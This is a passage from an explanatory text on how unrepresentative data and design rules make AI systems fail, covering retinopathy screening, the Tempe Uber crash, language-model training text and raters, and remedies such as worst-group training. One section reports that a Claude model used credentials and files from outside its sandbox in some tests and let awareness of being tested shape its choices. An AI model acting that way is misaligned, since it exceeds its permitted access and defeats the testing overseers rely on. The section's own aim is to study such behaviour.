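Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had matched specialists in earlier tests on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses had previously photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and results could take weeks. The system could return them within minutes.

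The system's designers made it reject any photograph that was blurred or partly dark, to avoid wrong answers. This precaution was sensible but poorly suited to the clinics. A camera gets a good view of the back of the eye only if the pupil is wide open, which requires a dark room unless staff use eye drops. Many clinics had no room they could darken, and nurses had to photograph large numbers of patients quickly. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%.

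Nurses retook the pictures where they could. If the system still gave no result, the patient had to see a specialist at another site, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease in the photograph. That could mean a long journey and a day's lost pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for fear of sending them on unnecessary trips. Slow internet connections also caused delays. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of people screened that day from about 200 to 100.

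The accuracy figures from stored photographs did not reflect this problem because they covered only images good enough to grade. If a system rejects 21% of images and is correct on 95% of the rest, it gives a correct result for only 75% of all images. Leaving out the ungradable images was a form of selection in the test data, though not necessarily in the training data.

The main causes of the failure were a design rule and the clinics' conditions. Training on more photographs from ordinary clinics might have let the system grade some of the images it rejected, but Beede and colleagues did not test this. Some pictures are too dark for anyone to read, and avoiding those requires a darker room or a better camera.

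Accepting poor photographs is also risky. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes another retinopathy program that detected 87% of cases in validation but only 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India. At worst, it wrongly flagged 86% of people without the disease. Mirugwe attributes part of the decline to the clinics' cameras, which do not require eye drops and produced poorer images than those in the validation data.

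### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the software's records to reconstruct what it did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected her.

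| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
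| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected her in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Two or three positions in a row would have shown that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Without them, the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the road as a vehicle or bicycle normally does.

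The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could recognise pedestrians, but it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to anyone outside a crossing. To predict that such a person would cross, it had to have classified them continuously as a pedestrian and measured their movement.

This was an assumption about the operating environment that Uber's engineers had built into the software, not a measured sampling error. People pushing bicycles at night may well have been rare in the training data, which could explain the changing classifications, but the NTSB did not establish this. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks. Uber therefore had reason to expect such pedestrians, whatever its training data contained.

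Other design decisions also left the car unable to stop in time. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to prevent violent braking after false alarms. After that second, the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because its radar and the radar in Uber's system could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

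The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of operators. It noted that the company had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It listed the pedestrian's crossing, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight as further factors.

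Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the newer software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation does not show which change produced this result, since Uber had also kept developing the rest of the software.

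On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The reported facts do not establish that training data was the cause. Closures are uncommon, so the data may have included too few examples of them, but an outdated map or a faulty planning rule could lead to the same behaviour.

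### What case reports leave out

Case reports are a selected sample of failures. The Tempe crash led to a federal investigation because somebody died, and the Michigan researchers could study the sepsis alarm because they had access to the hospital's records. Organisations that discover a failure privately may prefer not to disclose it. *Five AI Fails* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, says that planning for failure makes people uncomfortable, so they avoid discussing it.

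Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. A collision is obvious, but a patient the sepsis alarm misses looks like any other patient with a late diagnosis. A sick person the cost-based program leaves out may never learn that it exists. Researchers found both problems only by comparing thousands of scores with medical records.

Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, which also requires a count of the times a system worked without incident. Most products have no public count of this kind. If two products each have ten reported failures, but hospitals have used the first a thousand times and the second a million times, the first has a failure rate a thousand times as high, even though the reports alone would make them look equally safe.

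Mirugwe reports that 60 of the 950 AI-based medical devices authorised in the United States by November 2024, or about 6%, had been recalled. This figure also does not measure the chance that a device will give a patient a wrong result, because it counts each recalled device once, regardless of how widely it is used or how serious its fault is.

Waymo is a partial exception because it publishes its mileage. The Fortune article reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This puts the freeway incident in proportion, but an average over so many miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a closed road.

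Case reports also cannot show what share of failures comes from unrepresentative training data. The cases here suggest that labels and design rules matter more, but those causes are also easier to find. An investigator may find the definition of a label or a rule about braking in a company's documents, but needs to know what is in a training sample to judge it. According to Mirugwe, the demographic make-up of the training data was disclosed for fewer than 30% of authorised AI medical devices.

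## Language models compared with the people they serve

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and its behaviour depends on two samples of people. One is everyone whose writing is in its training text. The other is a much smaller group of raters the developer pays to compare the model's answers. Developers rarely publish either sample in full, but outsiders can examine one large public source of training text and put the same questions to a model and to the public.

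### Whose writing

Most large text collections draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at more than 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media. Common Crawl tries to make each monthly crawl "a representative and diverse sample", but nobody has a complete list of web pages to sample from at random. Developers filter the archive heavily before training on it, but as Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, filtering cannot recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

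The table compares each language's share of a crawl from early 2026 with its number of speakers. The figures come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language models by staff at RWS, a language-services company. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
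| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 100 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 160 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 17 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 30 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 420 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 20 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 6 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.8 |

The software that identifies the languages probably undercounts some that do not use the Latin alphabet, but that could not explain the figure for Tagalog, which uses it. Burkert and his colleagues attribute that figure to the internet in the Philippines being mostly in English.

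It is unclear whether the crawler or the web itself is responsible for the large share of English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, which would mean the crawl contains slightly too little of it. OBDILCI's *English@Web*, from a group that studies languages on the internet, disputes this and estimates about 20% of web pages, which would make English's share of the crawl twice its share of the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English speakers at 18.5% of the world's speakers. Better crawling could bring English close to that share if OBDILCI is right, but if W3Techs is right, much of the missing text in other languages is not on the web.

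Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, 29.7% of pages have a European ending such as .de, 8.9% an Asian one, 3.0% a South American one and 0.6% an African one. Another 45% end in .com or .net and could come from anywhere, so these figures understate every continent's share, North America's most of all.

The kind of text varies by language too. FineWeb2, a filtered version of Common Crawl for languages other than English, covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from Bible and Wikipedia sites, and most of those documents are Bible text, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). State media make up a larger share of some small collections. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 17.8% of the Uyghur pages to state media, against 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. Russia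 and China publish plenty of state media, but it makes up a small share because there are so many other pages in Russian and Chinese.

### Whose ratings

After training on text, a model can continue a passage but is not yet good at answering questions. Developers therefore show raters two or more answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model to predict these preferences, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The preferences of a few dozen people can therefore affect every answer the model gives.

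In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of five developers for information about the raters. Only two papers, both from 2022, described them in any detail. OpenAI used about 40 contractors, of whom 53% were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States; 68% were White, and about 80% were 45 or younger.

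The two companies also selected raters differently. OpenAI preferred candidates who agreed with its researchers on test cases. Anthropic did not screen for agreement and hoped that a varied group would make up for the lack of checking.

For later models, Chalkidis found almost no information about who the raters were. Raters also supply a shrinking share of the data, because developers increasingly have one model judge or write answers for another. Meta reported in 2024 that most of the data for this stage of Llama 3's training came from models. Describing the human raters would no longer fully show whose preferences shaped the result.

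### Measuring the distance from a group

Because both samples are mostly hidden, researchers study the finished model. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

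Suppose a survey asks how much a new law would help and offers four possible answers. The table shows the percentage of responses for each answer from younger people, older people and each of three imaginary models.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Match with younger | Match with older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Older people | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
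| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Model C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The distance between two rows is the smallest number of steps needed to turn one into the other, where each step moves one answer to a neighbouring option. We can turn 100 answers from Model A into those of younger people in 50 steps by moving 20 from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", 20 from "a fair amount" to "not much", and 10 from "not much" to "not at all". The maximum for 100 answers is 300 steps, if all of them had to move from one end to the other, so the match is 1 − 50/300 = 0.83. With *N* answer options and an average of *D* steps per answer, the formula is 1 − *D*/(*N* − 1). A model's overall score is its average match over all the questions.

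Model B always gives younger people's favourite answer, yet it matches them less well than Model A because it leaves out everyone who disagrees. Model C picks at random and matches both groups well. A high score can therefore come from having no clear leaning at all, which matters in reading the real results:

| OpenAI model | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (text only) | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
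| davinci (text only) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-003 (text and ratings) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

Text-davinci-003, the model adjusted with human ratings, was closer to liberals than to conservatives, and closer to people with high incomes than to people with low ones. The models trained only on text leaned slightly the other way. The larger difference was that text-davinci-003 matched everyone less well. On most questions it gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, like Model B, and its answers expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time. Some of the small model ada's high scores may be due to answers that resemble Model C's.

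All 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did. Every model was a poor match for certain groups, including people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. OpenAI's 2022 raters included almost nobody over 65, which is consistent with the poor match for that age group, though Santurkar and colleagues caution that different people may have rated its commercial models. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match a little, but models still matched some groups better than others.

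In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues used the World Values Survey to compare OpenAI's GPT with people in different countries. They found that GPT answered most like people in the United States and culturally similar countries. The survey's most recent wave covered 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Whether the answers mean anything

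These models are now obsolete, and critics have since questioned the method itself. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews the dispute. Several studies have found that models answer like Americans or other Westerners, even when the question is in another language. But one study that used a different survey found GPT-4 closer to Chinese values than to American or Arab ones. Models' answers can also change when a question is slightly reworded, and may differ between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

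Santurkar and colleagues expected part of this problem, so they repeated their analysis with other layouts and with the options in a different order. Their conclusions held. They did not settle whether a leaning in multiple-choice answers would also appear in conversation.

Another objection concerns a survey based on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The researcher chooses a constant in the formula for each cultural score, so the distance between a model's score and a published country score depends on that choice. For example, a model that scores 40 is closer to a country at 50 than to one at 80, but adding a constant of 40 to the model's score alone would move it to 80. The objection does not apply to Santurkar's method, which compares answers directly.

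*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that the usual measures treat each question separately, although a person's answers to different questions tend to be correlated. Suppose half of a population says yes to both of two questions and the other half says no to both. A model that says yes to each question half the time, independently, would match the population perfectly on each question. But half the time it would say yes to one question and no to the other, which nobody in the population does.

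For the Meta study *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or for comfort after a loss. They had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among prepared answers that reflected different values. Each country's sample matched its population on attributes such as age, gender and education. Then 21 models wrote their own answers to the same requests, and another model, GPT-4o, judged which values each answer reflected.

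The researchers used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. In every country, people's values varied widely on both scales. In English, all 21 models gave answers that almost entirely favoured secular values and autonomy, matching only 41% of people's preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values.

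This is better evidence of a lean than the older studies provide, because the requests resemble ordinary use and the models come from many developers. The 41% is less certain because GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with the researchers' own labels on 80% to 91% of the prepared answers, depending on the language and the scale. As a language model, GPT-4o may also share the leanings of the models it judged.

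The models seem to know about other values. At least one of four answers was traditional in only 15% of cases when a model wrote them independently, but in 60% when the researchers asked for four answers that "represent diverse values". *The Culture Within* (2026) found that countries with similar survey answers also had similar internal representations in models, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Geographical distance alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey.

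### How well models work in different languages

Language models tend to handle a language worse when less of the web is written in it. Burkert and his colleagues had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back again, and a panel of three models compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with a language's share of the web text in Common Crawl, measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, going from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as going from 0.1% to 1%. The share accounts for about three quarters of the variation in quality between languages (0.86² = 0.74). The gap between languages is narrowing as new models appear.

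The correlation does not prove that scarce text is the cause, because the major developers also give extra training and testing to the most widely supported languages. But the experiments with multilingual training mixtures support that explanation, since models did well in a language if they had enough text in it.

The same models were much worse at judging grammar. Linguists wrote 100 difficult sentences in each language, half of them with an error, and the models had to find the faulty ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. In most of their mistakes, the models accepted a faulty sentence, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a model to check a contract or a medical leaflet. The score is a poor measure of how the models handle everyday text, however, because the linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five other models had misjudged.

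The choice of languages probably makes the overall results too favourable. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard, so that speakers would agree on what counts as an error. This excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. It also meant testing Arabic in its formal written form, so the results do not show how well a model understands people who write in Moroccan or Egyptian dialect.

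### Raters from many countries

If raters shape a model's answers, a broader group of raters might produce a different model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on subjects of their choice. At the start of each conversation, up to four models replied and the participant rated every reply.

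The models' ranking depended on who did the rating. One model ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, another ranked seven places lower among people in Asia, and a third ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking from any 100 raters was quite unreliable. The ranking also depended on the topic, as some models did well on controversial topics and badly on neutral ones.

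They then simulated choosing one model for everybody by letting different groups of participants pick their favourite and checking how well it suited the rest. When only men chose, the result was worse for everyone else. Compared with a choice by a representative group of 100 Americans, a choice by 100 White Americans was at least as good for the American sample overall but worse for people who were not White. The average hid the worse result for the minority, much as overall accuracy had hidden such differences in the face-analysis audits.

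Even the most popular model was American participants' first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. This limits what better sampling of raters can achieve, because even a perfectly representative group would have to settle on a model that most people would not have chosen.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Zhang and colleagues released its successor, Community Alignment, with their study. It contains 233,319 comparisons in several languages by people in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

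They also found that recruiting more varied raters does not help if the answers they choose from are too similar. If a religious person writes about a bereavement and would like an answer that mentions faith, but every answer on offer is secular, the person's choice reveals nothing about that wish. The researchers tried four training methods on PRISM's requests and answers, and none could reliably teach a model traditional values, because the 21 models that wrote the answers had supplied too few that reflected those values. Community Alignment therefore uses answers that its makers asked a model to make different from one another.

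### Whom a general-purpose model should represent

All these measurements need a target population, and people disagree about which is the right one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's own judgement to more cases than its staff could handle (extension), provide evidence about what is true or good (evidence), or have a right to decide because the system affects them (authority). A developer that wants its own judgement applied should hire raters who agree with it, as OpenAI did. One that wants evidence should look for raters with knowledge or good sense. Only the authority role requires a sample of the public.

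Representing the users has the advantage that they are the people the model serves. The model could adapt to each user, which would avoid imposing one group's preferences on everybody. Santurkar and colleagues warn that such tailoring could deepen political divisions and leave people hearing only their own views. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer something bad for them, such as a model that pretends to be human. Representing current users also leaves out people who gave up on the model because it worked badly in their language.

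A national population is easier to measure, since good surveys exist. But no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and an exact match with the public would include its prejudices. If 60% of a country supports a policy, a model that reproduced this split would argue for the policy with six users in ten and against it with the other four. Telling every user that opinion is divided, and why, would be more useful, yet a multiple-choice test might score that answer as a poor match.

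Anthropic drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights when writing the principles it used to train earlier Claude models, calling the declaration "one of the most representative sources of human values we could find". The declaration has broad formal support from governments, but that support is not a sample of what people think. Chalkidis also objects that developers still choose the principles, whatever document they cite. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that researchers alone should not settle such questions, and suggested that an independent organisation might oversee them.

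Google instructs Gemini to answer factual questions neutrally, based on authoritative expert consensus, and to give several points of view where no consensus exists. This works for questions such as the boiling point of water, but someone still has to decide which questions experts can settle and which points of view deserve a mention.

The right population therefore depends on the question. Pharmacologists, not a poll, should determine a safe dose of a drug, but they have no special authority on whether abortion is wrong. PRISM's participants seem to have made a similar distinction. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of a model sharing their values at 54 on average, with opinions spread across the scale.

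### Safety tests as samples of situations

Developers also test how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm. Such a test covers a sample of situations, and its result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in the test and in real use. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it judges to be tests and 5% of those it judges to be real. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, its rate in use will be 4.8%. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 1.4% rate, just as more daytime photographs could not have revealed the pedestrian detector's errors at night.

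Anthropic has acknowledged this difficulty with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1%, against 39% for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, it more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

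A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, compared with 35% for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rate of misbehaviour the way weights corrected the detector's error rate.

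## Trials of methods for dealing with unrepresentative data

The most direct remedy for missing cases is to collect them. Training on real night images made pedestrian detectors better at night, and moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the agent's mistake. But new data costs money, so developers have to decide which cases to look for first.

### Collecting more of what is missing

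Developers often look for more examples of the cases a system gets wrong most often. But a high error rate doesn't mean that more examples would reduce it, since some cases are hard for any system. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, extra examples help a group most when the training data has few from that group and the system cannot learn the same thing from other groups.

Another common rule is to aim for equal numbers from every group. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tested whether equal shares are the best mix. One of their datasets was a variant of Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. The system has to name the type of bird whatever the background. Each combination of bird and background is a group, and waterbirds on land are usually the rarest of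 the four.

Pan and colleagues calculated the average accuracy across groups for 117,649 mixes in an idealised mathematical model with four such groups. Equal shares gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes scored above 91.8%. They then trained real networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets, and again many lopsided mixes did about as well as the equal one.

Pan and colleagues also calculate which change in the mix should raise accuracy fastest. In one test, repeating images from the small groups until all four groups were the same size left accuracy on the worst group at about 37%. Repeating images to reach the calculated mix instead raised it to 54%. Pan and colleagues chose starting mixes for which their model predicted a large advantage, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

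Collecting more data from underrepresented groups can also harm the people in them. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had targeted people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and paid them with $5 gift cards. Some workers said their supervisors had told them to play down the fact that they were recording faces. Google wanted its phones to recognise a wider range of owners, a goal that audits such as *Gender Shades* would support. It suspended the project after the report.

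Removing names from health records protects people in small groups less than others. Suppose a hospital shares records that give each patient's diagnosis, year of birth, sex and ethnicity. If 100 patients from one ethnic group are spread evenly over 80 birth years and both sexes, more than half will be the only person with their combination. Anyone who knows those three details about such a patient could find the diagnosis. In a group of 9,000, about 56 people would share each combination.

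A developer can limit what a system reveals about any one person by adding random noise during training, a technique called differential privacy. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that it lowers accuracy most for groups with few examples, because the system learns about them from only a handful of records. The technique can therefore undo some of the benefit of collecting extra data about these groups. Collecting data about small groups only for a test set exposes fewer people, since a few hundred cases are often enough to measure an error rate.

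### Why weights wear off

A developer who cannot collect more data from a small group can give the group's existing examples more weight. This method, called importance weighting, works well for simple models, but *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) reports that it can stop working in large networks.

They trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, and counted mistakes on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of the test pictures, while networks with the same weighting but different random starting values agreed on 78%. (The first figure is somewhat flattering, because it compares majority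 votes of nine networks.)

When a linear model can't get every training example right, weights determine which mistakes it makes. A large network can get them all right, so it doesn't have to trade one mistake for another. Suppose a program gives an input *x* the score *ax* + *b* and answers "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. It trains on one cat at *x* = −1, counted 256 times, and one dog at *x* = 1. With the usual loss, once *a* is large, the best *b* is −½ ln 256, or about −2.8, which puts the boundary between cats and dogs at *x* = 2.8/*a*. When *a* is 10, the boundary is at 0.28, so more of the line counts as "cat" than without the weight. But increasing *a* still reduces the loss, so training continues to increase it. When *a* reaches 100, the boundary is at 0.028, and it approaches 0, the halfway point between the two animals, where it would have been without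 any weights.

Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters stops *a* from growing and so preserves some of the weights' effect. However, the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, and there is no rule for choosing the right size. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. In a test with the language model BERT, the effect took more than 100 passes through the training data to wear off, while developers usually train BERT for three or four. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a fuller theory of why the effect fades.

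Removing some of the cats or dogs from the training set did change the networks' answers. Even after long training, they named the more common animal more often. The final boundary depends on where the training examples lie, so removing some of them can move it. Byrd and Lipton therefore suggest that a developer with plenty of data could cut down the larger class instead of using weights. The drawback is the loss of data.

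### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training reduces the average loss, so a network can do badly on a small group and still have a low average loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Their method records the group of every training example and starts by giving each group equal weight. After each example, it increases the weight of that example's group by an amount that depends on the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the network's parameters in proportion to the group's weight.

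Suppose two groups start with shares of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 2. The computer multiplies each share by *e* raised to the power (0.1 × loss), where 0.1 is the step size, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. After one update for each group, the shares are 0.46 and 0.54. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the shares would be 0.14 and 0.86. In practice, the second group's loss falls as that group gains influence, and the shares settle.

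At first the method often failed. One task was to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training and the new method both classified 41.1% of the worst-off group correctly on new pictures. Both networks had fitted nearly every training picture, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero and the method had little left to reduce. Weights lose their effect for the same reason.

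Sagawa and colleagues solved this problem with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, or by stopping training early. Neither network could then fit all the training examples, but only the ordinary one fit the large groups at the expense of the small ones. The table compares the best version of each method, with all figures in percent. "Balanced" means the computer drew examples from every group equally often.

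| Task | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Balanced, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.0 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.8 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

The worst group gained between 11 and 41 points, while the average fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Simple balancing achieved most of that gain on the pictures, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the sentences.

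A model can also memorise small groups more easily, so a low training loss on them is weaker evidence that it will do well on new examples. The Waterbirds training set had only 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant the developer chooses. This raised the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

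The main limitation is that someone has to know which groups matter and label every training example by group. A less demanding method trains the network in the ordinary way and then retrains only its last layer on a smaller set with equal numbers from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned to recognise the birds, and that the only problem is that the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

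Retraining the last layer sometimes seemed to help even when the smaller set was unbalanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that a subtle effect of the training procedure explained this, but their experiments didn't support the idea. Retraining brought no improvement when the new set had the same mix of groups as the old one. Versions that seemed to need no group labels had been balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the network got wrong.

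*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared these methods and found that worst-group training usually helped more than last-layer retraining but took longer. Methods that use explanations of a network's answers to find and suppress an accidental cue performed best on average but were harder to tune. On one artificial dataset, worst-group training corrected about half of the errors on small groups but made the network less accurate on large groups.

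### Specialised methods in fair comparisons

Worst-group training can only help groups that appear in the training data. Researchers have also invented many methods for places that supplied no training data. Most of these methods look for patterns that hold in every training location. The papers that introduce these methods usually report an improvement over ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) checked these improvements by training 45,900 networks. They compared ordinary training with eight other methods on seven collections of images, each from several sources. They held out one source at a time for testing and gave every method the same type of network and the same number of attempts to find good settings. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen sources, the best specialised method 67.2%, and worst-group training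 65.5%.

Ordinary training did better here than in earlier papers, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, tuned it carefully and varied the training images by cropping, flipping and recolouring them. Earlier researchers may have tuned their new methods more carefully than the ordinary training they compared them with.

Results also depended on which data was used to choose the settings. On a set of coloured digits, designed so that colour is a misleading cue, one specialised method scored 51.8% with settings chosen on the training sources and 70.2% with settings chosen on the test source. Ordinary training scored 52.0% and 58.5% respectively. The specialised method could therefore outperform ordinary training, but a developer without data from the test source would not have known which settings to use.

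Later comparisons mostly gave the same result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that researchers found the same pattern on the WILDS datasets, and that adding unlabelled data from the new place often failed to help. In the largest recent test, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and vibration data. The table shows accuracy in places that supplied no training data, except in the last column.

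| Task | Ordinary training | Best of eight specialised methods | Trained on data from the new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Positive or negative opinions | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

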